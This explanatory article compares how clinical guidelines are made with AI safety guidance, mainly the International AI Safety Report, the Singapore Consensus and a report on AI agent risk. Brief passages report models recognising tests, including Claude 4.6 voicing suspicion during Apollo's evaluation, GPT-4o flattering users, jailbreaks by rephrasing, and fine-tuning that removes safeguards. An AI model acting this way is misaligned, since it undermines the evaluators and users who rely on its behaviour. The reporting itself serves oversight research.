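# Guidance documents that turn AI safety research into practice for frontier developers

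## Safety guidance for AI developers and how clinical guidelines are made

Safety guidance for frontier AI developers consists of documents that turn research on the dangers of advanced AI into advice for the few companies that build the most capable models. Industry associations, governments, research groups and panels of scientists have written such documents since 2023. They range from a few pages to a few hundred.

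Guidance documents exist because AI safety research doesn't match the decisions developers have to make. The research is spread across hundreds of papers, and a typical paper covers one narrow matter, such as how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or how to spot deception in a model's internal activity. A company with a finished model must decide whether to release it, to whom, with what protections and after whose checks. No single paper settles these questions, and nobody has settled some parts of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) catalogues unresolved problems of this kind, including how to define an acceptable level of risk in a way that connects to actual harms, and how to trade off competing aims in a release decision when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure. It names developers' own safety and policy teams among those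 who should work on both.

### Basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on one of their models is not a frontier developer.

A *practice synthesis* is a document that condenses research, expert judgement or existing practice into guidance for people who must act on it. Examples include the issue briefs of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. A paper that reports one new experiment is not a practice synthesis, even if developers find it useful.

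Companies also write their own rules. A *frontier safety policy*, which some companies call a frontier AI framework, is a company's published protocol for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an early one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own. These policies usually set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the company has to put stronger protections in place. For example, a company might set the threshold at the ability to guide someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology through making a pathogen. If tests show that a new model can do this, the ordinary protections are no longer enough.

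Those protections are *safeguards*, measures that lower the chance or severity of harm from a model. Many documents call them mitigations. In the pathogen case, one safeguard is a filter that reads each conversation and blocks dangerous answers. Another is tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without the filter.

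A *third-party assessment* is a check of a developer's model or safety process by people outside the company. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An outside review of a company's argument that its model is safe also counts, even if the reviewer doesn't test the model.

### What counts as a clinical guideline

Doctors and medical researchers have been turning studies into advice for practitioners for decades, and they have developed a fairly exact procedure for it. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, a 2011 US Institute of Medicine report that followed a legislative mandate, provides the usual definition of clinical practice guidelines. It defines them as statements that include "recommendations intended to optimize patient care". The recommendations must be based on a systematic review and an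 assessment of the benefits and harms of each treatment option.

A *systematic review* searches for, selects and appraises all the studies on a question by rules that its authors fix in advance, which makes it much harder for them to pick the studies they like. The committee behind the report defined guidelines narrowly to separate them from other clinical advice, much of which rested on the opinion of whoever had written it.

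The Institute of Medicine committee found that recommendations varied substantially when guideline developers had no standard way of working, and that groups that followed a set procedure were more likely to produce good guidelines. No set of standards had everyone's endorsement at the time, so the committee wrote one. Under its standards, developers have to explain the reasoning for each recommendation, and they should train patient representatives to appraise evidence so that the representatives can take a real part in the discussion.

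### From a question to a recommendation

The first World Health Organization (WHO) guideline on drugs for obesity in adults, published in December 2025, is an example of this procedure (WHO, 2025). It covers liraglutide, semaglutide and tirzepatide, which imitate GLP-1, a hormone that slows digestion and makes people feel full for longer.

Guideline makers begin with a question, usually made up of four parts: a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) gives detailed guidance on the format. WHO's main question, for example, was how effective and safe the three drugs are in adults with overweight or obesity, compared with a placebo or no treatment, lifestyle programmes, other obesity drugs, or one another. "Do obesity drugs work?" would be too vague to start from.

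Next, before it saw the reviews, the panel decided which outcomes mattered. Members scored each outcome from 1 to 9, with 7 and above counting as critical. Body weight scored highest at 8.0, followed by quality of life, adverse events, major cardiovascular events such as heart attacks, and death. WHO treated cardiovascular events and death as critical even though they scored 6.9 and 6.8, just below the cutoff. Twelve more outcomes, including blood pressure, ranked as important but not critical. The review team also set the smallest change that would matter, which for weight was a 5% loss.

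Then came the evidence. WHO commissioned one systematic review for each drug from Cochrane, an international network that specialises in them, and the reviewers entered their plans in a public register. Cochrane's *GLP-1 drugs effective for weight loss, but more independent studies needed* gives the main results:

| Drug | Randomised trials | Participants | Average weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
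| Tirzepatide | 8 | 6,361 | about 16% |
| Semaglutide | 18 | 27,949 | about 11% |
| Liraglutide | 24 | 9,937 | 4–5% |

Tirzepatide and semaglutide do well against the 5% mark, and liraglutide is borderline. The reviewers found little or no difference between the drugs and a placebo for heart attacks and similar events, quality of life, or death. They also raised a concern that careful reviewing cannot remove, because the drugs' manufacturers had paid for most of the trials and had taken a substantial part in planning, running, analysing and reporting them.

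### Rating the certainty of the evidence

An average of many trials is only as reliable as the trials themselves, so reviewers rate how far to trust it using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). GRADE has four levels of *certainty*, meaning confidence that an estimated effect is close to the true one. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so the same drug can have good evidence for its effect on weight and poor evidence for its effect on deaths.

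| Certainty | Meaning | Example from WHO's guideline |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | Semaglutide with intensive behavioural therapy makes little or no difference to major cardiovascular events |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | Tirzepatide reduces weight |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | Behavioural therapy adds to the drugs' effect on weight |
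| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | The effect of liraglutide on deaths |

High certainty, as the top row shows, doesn't mean a large effect. One can be very sure that a treatment does next to nothing.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without assigning treatments, starts at low. Reviewers then mark a rating down for any of five reasons:

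- **Risk of bias:** the trials had flaws in their design or conduct.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or comparisons differed from those in the question.
- **Inconsistency:** the trials disagreed with one another.
- **Imprecision:** the data were too thin to pin down the size of the effect.
- **Publication bias:** unfavourable results may have stayed in a drawer.

They can also mark observational evidence up, for instance when a rigorous study finds a very large effect.

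GRADE relies on judgement rather than arithmetic. For liraglutide, WHO's ratings of the evidence on critical outcomes ranged from very low to moderate, but the panel voted to rate the evidence moderate overall, with members giving some credit to doctors' longer experience with the drug. Under GRADE, panels record such judgements next to the ratings so that others can challenge them.

### The panel and its interests

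A panel, rather than the reviewers, writes the recommendations. WHO's panel had 18 members when it began drafting, including clinicians, ethicists, health economists and two people living with obesity.

Every candidate had to declare financial and other interests, and WHO staff searched the web and recent publications for interests they had not declared. WHO automatically excluded shareholders of companies that make these drugs and anyone involved in those companies' boards. Researchers who had worked on trials of the drugs could join only if they had not led the trial and the money had gone to their institution. WHO also posted the proposed names on its website for comment. It received no comments, but one of its regional offices found a conflict, and WHO removed that candidate.

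The rules allowed some members with financial ties to take part. One was an investigator on a semaglutide trial with funding from the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, and participated fully because he received no personal income from the trial. Another declared nothing, but a 2024 publication of his had disclosed honoraria and grants to his institution, none directly related to the drugs. He was allowed to take part but not to chair. Strict rules for the panel also don't reduce manufacturers' influence over the trials, which WHO lists among the guideline's limitations.

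### How firmly to recommend

Once the evidence is rated, the panel works through a fixed list of considerations, starting with benefits and harms. It then considers how much patients value the outcomes, what the treatment costs, whether it is worth the cost, how it affects health inequalities, and whether people will accept it and health systems can deliver it. At the start of its meeting, before looking at any evidence, WHO's panel agreed to decide by a 60% majority when it could not reach full consensus.

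The panel then chooses a *strength of recommendation*. A strong recommendation means the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and nearly everyone should follow it. A conditional one means the balance is less clear, or the right choice depends on the patient and the setting. Strength is rated separately from certainty but depends partly on it. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) says panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low, except in special circumstances.

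WHO's main recommendation, that adults with obesity may use these drugs as long-term treatment, is conditional and based on moderate-certainty evidence. That evidence was good enough to allow a strong recommendation, and several members argued for one. They gave way because long-term data were limited (the median trial lasted 52 weeks, and people might take the drugs for life), costs were high and uncertain, patients' expectations varied, and the drugs could widen health inequalities. WHO also cited health systems that were not ready. A second recommendation, that patients on the drugs may also have intensive behavioural therapy, is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence.

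A third option, which gets less attention, is the *good practice statement*. A panel can issue one without formally rating the evidence when the advice is clear and essential, the net benefit is large, indirect evidence supports it, and collecting direct evidence would take more effort than it is worth. WHO's panel did this for counselling on diet and exercise. The review had not shown that counselling made the drugs work better, but the panel reasoned that counselling is a basic part of obesity care, already common and low in risk. Good practice statements are useful, but they depend on the panel being right about what is obvious.

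### Outside review and updating

A draft then goes to people who had no part in it. Nine external reviewers checked WHO's draft for errors and gaps in the data. They could comment on the recommendations but not change their wording. A public consultation in September 2025 drew 290 readers and 16 full responses. About fifteen months passed between the panel's first meeting and publication, which is quick.

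Updating tends to be slower. Typical cycles exceed two years, according to Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) in *GUIDE*, while biomedical databases grow by more than a million citations a year. WHO's answer is a "living guideline". WHO staff will review new evidence every six months, and the whole panel will consider a finding only if it could change the strength or direction of a recommendation or justify a new one.

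Lin and colleagues tried a different remedy, in which AI agents searched for studies, sorted them and extracted the data, while medical experts made the final decisions. The agents saved the most time on this clerical work. On 12 questions from British eye-care guidelines, the system's ratings of how certain the evidence was matched the original ones 86% of the time. Without the experts and the checks built around them, agreement fell to 69%.

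### Judging a guideline

Guidelines vary in quality, and researchers have a standard tool for appraising them. The AGREE Trust's *AGREE II Instrument* has 23 items in six domains:

1. **Scope and purpose:** the overall aim, the specific health questions and the patients the guideline is for.
2. **Stakeholder involvement:** whether the right professionals took part, and whether the developers sought the views of patients and intended users.
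3. **Rigour of development:** how the developers found and weighed the evidence, reached their recommendations and planned for updates.
4. **Clarity of presentation:** whether the recommendations are specific and easy to find.
5. **Applicability:** advice on putting the recommendations into practice, including obstacles and costs.
6. **Editorial independence:** whether funders or members' competing interests could have shaped the content.

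AGREE II has no pass mark, because the importance of each domain depends on what the user needs. The AGREE Trust allows its use on recommendation documents that did not follow the standard method, but warns that these tend to score poorly. The tool measures only method, so a panel could follow every step correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

Readers can ask much the same questions of any practice synthesis for frontier developers. Who wrote it, and did they have a stake in the advice? How did they get from their material to their conclusions? Is it for developers, or for governments and others who oversee them? Does it rest on experiments, expert opinion, or simply what companies already do? How firmly does it recommend each practice? Who will update it, and when?

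## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities

Two documents are closest to the research. The International AI Safety Report reviews what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and about ways to manage those risks. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities builds on that review and lists the research that should come next. Together they do the work of the WHO guideline's reviewers but little of its panel's, since the Report makes no policy recommendations and the Consensus recommends topics to study.

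### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the report. According to the UK government's notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

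More than 30 people from universities, research institutes and non-profit groups wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). None of them lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. Subject specialists read early drafts, then senior researchers, civil-society organisations and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, received a consolidated draft for review. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate.

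The same draft went to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominees of governments and international organisations. The panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy or regulatory approach. The published list of nominating countries has 29 names, including China and the UK but not the United States, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are based.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, which give Bengio, as chair, the final say on its scope, writers, content and wording. WHO's panel, by contrast, could settle disputes by vote. Leaving the decision to one person is quicker and stops governments from bargaining over sentences, but it also makes the balance of the text depend heavily on one scientist's judgement.

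### How the writers choose evidence and handle disagreement

The 2024 rules call for comprehensive coverage of scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence. They allow sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait, but require them to be high quality. They contain no search procedure, no criteria for including a study and no scale for rating certainty, so the report is an expert review. Readers have to trust that the writers and their many reviewers caught the studies that matter, whereas a systematic review would let them check.

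Bengio, Clare and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and acknowledge that its quality varies. They describe robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For other risks, particularly those that may come with future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

The rules on disagreement are more exact. The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisory panel to consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. Panel members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The government's notice still described this arrangement in July 2025, during work on the second edition.

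The first edition reports broad agreement that AI systems of the time couldn't escape human control, but wide disagreement about the next several years, with some experts calling such a loss of control implausible and others likely. Policymakers can use this account of where experts disagree, but it is harder to tell how much dissent there was within the panel. The 2026 edition has no appendix of dissenting views, and its disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Because panel members don't endorse the text, the lack of recorded dissent doesn't show that they agreed with it.

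### What it concludes about safeguards and risk management

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing shorter updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report because a yearly report goes out of date quickly. Two updates came out in 2025. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), was published in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. AAP reported in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the number of AI companies with risk-management frameworks had more than doubled during the year, but that it remained uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice.

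In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025. The count does not measure whether the companies' models became safer.

The International AI Safety Report's chapter on risk management explains why these risks are hard to manage. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly. Test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Developers also have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and the pace of development pushes them to put speed ahead of caution.

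According to the International AI Safety Report, tricking a model into harmful output has become harder, but users can still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The report recommends *defence-in-depth*, which means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Because some incidents are still expected, it also includes a section on helping society absorb and recover from them.

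The International AI Safety Report suggests that no single safeguard is enough. Because it makes no recommendations, it doesn't tell a developer how many layers are enough, or how strong they should be before a release. Some of its evidence is also out of date. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus group described a different situation in cybersecurity, in which new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

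### How the Singapore Consensus came about

Singapore's government hosted the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, and the document followed twelve days later. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe how they made it:

1. A planning committee of eight scientists wrote a consultation draft. It drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.
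2. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the meeting for comment.
3. The drafters revised it several times as participants responded in writing and in person.

This is a sensible way to produce a long document from a short meeting. It also gives the committee a lot of influence, because participants who object to a topic have to argue for removing it from the existing text.

The second edition followed the same process and built on the first. Participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out in July with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The steering committee had grown to 14 members, including academics from North America, China and Singapore and the head of the developers' Frontier Model Forum. The more than 100 contributors include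 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

The Singapore Consensus calls its agenda a complement to the International AI Safety Report, and most of its parts refer to a matching chapter in the report. Bengio chairs the report and sat on both Singapore committees. Two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the 2026 report, as did several other contributors to the Consensus. This overlap helps keep the two documents consistent, but it also means that agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

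### Four areas of research

The agenda follows the defence-in-depth idea and sorts research by the point at which it could stop a harm.

The Singapore Consensus puts risk assessment first. Researchers need to know how severe and how likely a harm is, but present tests can only set a lower limit, because the worst behaviour a tester finds may not be the worst there is. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how readily its GPT-4o model flattered users and affirmed unhealthy behaviour. Tests are even less reliable when models recognise them. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Claude 4.6, the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its results couldn't provide reliable evidence of good behaviour. The Singapore Consensus calls for tests that models can't easily recognise, and for secure facilities where, ideally, outside evaluators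 can't reach the model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests they run.

The second area, development, borrows a sequence from safety engineering in which developers specify what the system should do, build it, and then verify that it works as specified. The building stage still has far to go. In a 2025 competition, entrants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add that such attacks still take much more work than before because of developers' efforts.

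Control research concerns systems that are already running. It covers monitors that filter a model's output, and the harder question of whether people can use weaker AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones they don't. Unusually for a research agenda, the Singapore Consensus warns that better methods for overseeing very capable systems could also help companies build systems that humans can't reliably monitor, so work labeled as safety research may bring no net gain in safety.

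Societal resilience means preparing for harm that other safeguards fail to prevent. It includes reporting incidents, patching software quickly, tracing harmful models and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 Singapore Consensus treated it as a subsection of control. The 2026 version makes it a fourth area, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions show prevention alone isn't working. It cites, among other evidence, a Unicef study in which 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. The change also extends the work beyond developers, who can improve their models' filters but can't screen DNA orders or patch a hospital's software.

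### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus argue that competing companies and countries have reason to cooperate on some safety work because it gives nobody much of an edge. The 2025 edition defines *areas of mutual interest* as research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 edition sets a lower bar, requiring only that developers can collaborate on the work with minimal downside. Both compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety.

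Shared filters for training data are the most convincing case. Developers can easily share a filter that removes child sexual abuse material or bioweapon protocols, and none of them benefits from having that material in its data. Pooled reports of serious incidents are another good candidate.

Other examples look more expensive, such as *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, which are features built into computer chips that could prove who is running what. Rivals or governments could use them to check that an agreement is being kept without seeing trade secrets. Engineers would still have to make these mechanisms efficient and fit them into data centres. Song and colleagues thought that a company might want to warn others when it finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

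The Singapore Consensus goes further in its pages for policymakers, stating that agreeing on research and sharing much of the results serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That seems too strong. The International AI Safety Report lists developers' incentive to keep important information proprietary as one of the main obstacles to managing risk, and many people contributed to both documents. The comparison with aviation is also a little generous to AI, since aircraft makers pool accident data in an industry where public authorities investigate crashes.

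### Open-weight models, from problem to research

The treatment of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, shows how the agenda turns a concern into a research task and how it changed in a year.

In 2025 open-weight models took up one paragraph in a section on robustness. Song and colleagues noted that users could often undo these models' safeguards with only dozens of steps of *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small set of examples. By 2026 the subject had its own section and a place among three groups of priorities that the drafters called critical. Open-weight models were by then an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Developers of closed models had begun to rate some of their models as "high" risk for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had added safeguards. An open-weight model that reaches the same level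 some months later doesn't come with those safeguards. Anyone who runs it on their own computer can switch off a content filter, and nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

The drafters don't conclude that developers should stop releasing weights. Open models spread power more widely and make safety research easier, and they note that some models could do more harm closed than open, by concentrating power or holding back science. So they ask for research that would make release safer:

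- **Filtering the training data.** This is the most promising method so far. O'Brien and colleagues removed biohazard-related text from a model's training data in 2025, and the model became over ten times more resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. Nobody yet knows which other capabilities this works for, or how to do it well at scale.
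- **Unlearning that survives tampering.** *Unlearning* methods try to suppress a capability the model already has. The best of them withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in tests by outside researchers. That looks better than dozens, though the figures come from different studies, and several hundred steps is still a small obstacle.
- **Testing for the worst case.** A developer that plans to release weights ought to find out what the model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. Few do this at present, and researchers don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.
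- **Tracing models.** Watermarks in a model's weights or its text could help investigators work out where a harmful model came from. It is unclear how well watermarks hold up after fine-tuning.

The drafters add resilience to the list, since prevention can't be relied on once the weights are public.

The Singapore Consensus doesn't include a rule for deciding whether to release a model. A developer could accept every item on its agenda and still not know whether to publish its next model's weights. The agenda does ask researchers for practical thresholds that mark when a capability becomes an unacceptable risk, but until those exist, each company has to pick its own.

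### Who can act on the agenda

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues hope to inform research funding, standards and international coordination, and they assign none of the tasks to anyone. For the open-weight priorities, a plausible division would be this:

| Priority | Who could do the research | Who could use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developers, and others able to train models from scratch | Any developer, before training |
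| Unlearning that survives tampering | University and company researchers | Developers that release weights |
| Testing after hostile retraining | Developers and outside evaluators | Developers, when deciding on a release |
| Tracing models | University researchers | Sites that host models, and investigators |
| Resilience to misuse | Researchers working with governments | Governments, DNA suppliers, software maintainers |

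The document is most useful to funders and researchers. For each topic, it covers what has changed in the past year, what works and what doesn't, with references. A grant-maker could turn many of these entries into calls for proposals.

The 2026 edition's guide for policymakers sorts the research into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to mental health, and lists some 35 directions that experts judge most urgent. It doesn't rank the directions within or across areas, so it doesn't help a funder who can afford only five of them decide which to support.

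The most useful passages for policymakers may be those on problems that don't mainly need more research. The drafters consider the science on child sexual abuse material and fake nude images fairly mature, and think the difficulty lies in standards and adoption. They also want governments to introduce reporting rules that would give researchers better data from developers.

Developers come last among the main report's audiences, though they can already act on a few items, such as filtering training data and testing open models after hostile retraining. The report also describes publishing detailed specifications for model behaviour as an emerging best practice. But it doesn't grade how strongly it recommends each practice, so a company can't tell which ones it would be negligent to skip.

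### What kind of consensus it is

The Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that the purpose of the first meeting was to "identify and demonstrate consensus". Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the planning committee, told Euronews (2025) that the AI summit in Paris a few months earlier had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government had been clever to show otherwise. This is a reasonable diplomatic aim, but a meeting held to demonstrate agreement is not a neutral test of whether it exists.

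Neither edition reports a vote or prints a dissent. Contributors are listed because they attended and commented, and a note says that their views are their own and don't necessarily reflect those of their organisations. So an OpenAI researcher's name on the list doesn't commit OpenAI to anything or show that the researcher agrees with every page. The hosts went further in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describing the 2025 document as reflecting the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts from 11 countries".

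In the conclusion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report a high level of agreement, but add that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research. That is a large exception for a document about priorities, and they don't say who disagreed or about what. The first edition was more informative about disagreement over loss of control, because it quoted the International AI Safety Report's account of how far experts differ on it. The 2026 section on that risk omits the passage and reports "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like invasive species online. Readers can't tell whether opinion has narrowed or the drafters just dropped the quotation.

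The contributors do seem to agree that all of these topics deserve study. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* page sets roughly that standard when it refers to research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". This kind of agreement is easy to reach because nobody has to give anything up, but it still has some value. People from rival American and Chinese companies helped with a text which states that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and none of them seems to have insisted on a printed objection.

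Other procedures would show more about the group's priorities and disagreements. Oxford Martin AIGI, in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed that a United Nations panel on AI publish notes of dissenting opinions, with an advisory council that could amend and approve the text by a two-thirds majority. Votes on wording would let political bodies dilute the science, which may be a good reason for the Singapore organisers to avoid them. The organisers could instead ask participants to score the 35 research directions, as WHO's panel scored its outcomes, and publish the distribution of scores. Funders could then see which directions the group ranks highest and where it disagrees.

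## The Singapore report on managing the risks of AI agents

Alongside the 2026 edition of the Consensus, Bengio and colleagues published the *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management*, which companies can act on sooner than a research agenda. It covers *AI agents*, which plan a task and carry it out over several steps, for example by editing files, browsing the web or making payments. An agent may act on a bad idea before its user can reject it, as they could with a chatbot's bad advice.

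### Why the meeting added a second document

Companies released far more agents in 2025 than before and gave them more autonomy. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that works through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. It launched with few security controls. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that helped organise the meeting, expected these trends to continue. IMDA's event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, lists rapid growth in agent deployments among the changes since the first meeting.

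General frameworks for managing AI risk gave little guidance on agents, and the drafters feared that doubts about agents' reliability and security were holding back adoption. The report therefore extends the meeting's work from research priorities to what developers and users of agents should do now. Each principle comes with a box that divides the work among the companies involved.

### How the drafters chose and supported the principles

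The drafters first collected hazards from several published lists, including a Chinese standards committee's report, guidance by cybersecurity agencies in five English-speaking countries, and a top ten from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit security group. They then paired each hazard with a principle that should reduce it. They don't claim that their list is complete.

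For each principle, the drafters gathered developers' documents and research papers, which show what people do in practice, and laws, standards and official guidance, which show what authorities require or recommend. Where several sources have independently adopted or recommended the same thing, the drafters treat this as one of their "signals of convergence", which practitioners can use as guidance. Meeting participants and other experts then commented on the text over several rounds, much as they did for the Consensus itself.

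This is a reasonable way to survey a young field quickly, but it leaves out most of what a guideline panel would do. The drafters set no rules for finding or selecting sources, and they do not rate the certainty of the evidence or the strength of their advice. One aim was to ground risk management in developer practice and "peer-reviewed research", but many of the papers they cite are preprints.

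The Singapore report acknowledges several limits. It covers only risks that agents create or make worse, and it groups its principles by stage of development for convenience, although most apply throughout an agent's life. It presents its findings as "exploratory" and not as a definitive framework, because developers and governments agree less about these risks than about older areas of AI risk. It also leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, the danger that worries many safety researchers most. The closing pages claim that the report "establishes a shared agentic AI risk management baseline", but "exploratory" is the more accurate description.

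### The ten principles

| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | The agent has only the access that its current task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority |
| | Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct and verify what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria match the agent's autonomy, abilities and setting |
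| | Adversarial resilience | The system can withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| | Multi-agent stability | Agents that are sound individually don't fail through their interactions |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | The running agent keeps the properties that its testers approved |
| | Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions |
| | Legibility | People can understand how it planned and why it chose its tools |
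| | Human oversight | People make the decisions at set points, depending on risk and reversibility |

### Least privilege in detail

The report treats least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement. The principle addresses the risk that an agent acquires or uses abilities its task doesn't require, such as wider access to a company's systems.

Security engineers have long given each person or program only the access it needs. A payroll clerk's account, for example, opens the payroll system but not the customer database. Bengio and colleagues also want an agent's access to change with its task, so an agent that has moved from reading invoices to drafting emails should lose access to the invoices. An agent that needs more access should have to get explicit authorisation, rather than rely on broad permissions granted when its owner installed it. It should also run in a closed-off environment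 to limit the damage from mistakes.

The box of advice splits this work up:

- **Agent developers** build the agent around a model. They should tie permissions to the current task, rule some actions out entirely, check tool requests before they run, and cap how often the agent can call its tools.
- **Deployers** put the agent to work. They should fit the limits to their own setting, decide which out-of-scope actions need fresh approval, and keep the agent from having too much control over the computer it runs on.
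- **Cloud platforms** should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

Whoever controls the product has to enforce the isolation. A frontier developer that sells its own coding agent would do this itself, whereas a bank that runs an open-source agent on rented servers would share the job with its cloud provider. This division is sensible and quite specific about who does what, but the report is less specific about how much protection is enough and gives no figure for any of the caps.

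#### What governments ask for

The report cites five texts from three countries in support. The most detailed is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide for organisations that use agents. It recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need. For example, a coding assistant may not need to search the whole web if it already has up-to-date software documentation. The framework advises organisations to block a tool through access controls, which is more dependable than instructing the agent not to use it. It also says that employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

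According to Bengio and colleagues, the other four are:

- a draft from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which wants privileges customised to each agent
- recommendations from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which tell deployers to enforce least privilege and forbid agents administrator rights
- a guide from a Chinese industry alliance, which adds periodic reviews of permissions
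- work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the tools that agents use.

They acknowledge that none of this is enforceable regulation, but conclude that the texts make least privilege a "baseline requirement". That claim is stronger than the five texts support. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from August 2025, summarises a workshop where about 140 experts discussed ways to classify agents' tools. One of its tables sorts agents by whether they can only read or also change things, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. The page adds that others may want finer grades of permission or trust, but it never mentions least privilege or recommends a particular limit. Without that text, and with less weight given to the draft and the industry guide, official support for the claim comes mostly from IMDA's voluntary framework and one Chinese ministry's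 advice.

#### What companies do

The report also mixes different kinds of company examples. Some describe how companies run their own agents. OpenAI's Codex coding agents work in isolated environments, with network access off by default and file edits confined to the active workspace. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, limits the files the agent can change and its network connections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek manages many sandboxes at once and adjusts the isolation to the workload.

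Others are advice or proposals. OpenAI has argued that developers should exclude some actions and make others wait for a person's approval. Google wants permissions to follow the task and the user's intent. Huawei's cloud business warns people who install OpenClaw "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". Amazon's cloud division presents its own access-management product as a way to enforce least privilege, and Alibaba, Cisco and Okta have jointly drafted a specification for authorising what agents do. These documents show that the companies support least privilege or have a commercial interest in it, but only the accounts of their own agents show that anyone has put it into practice.

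### When agreement counts as evidence

Bengio and colleagues infer from several companies' use of a practice that it can guide others, and they then use boxes to instruct companies. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the companies came to agree on the practice.

Adoption is informative when a company has seen the results of a practice and accepted a drawback to use it. Switching off network access by default makes a coding agent less convenient, so OpenAI presumably had a reason to do it. Adoption also shows that a practice is feasible, which a guideline panel has to consider. Sandboxing a coding agent, for example, is practical, since rival companies do it in products on sale.

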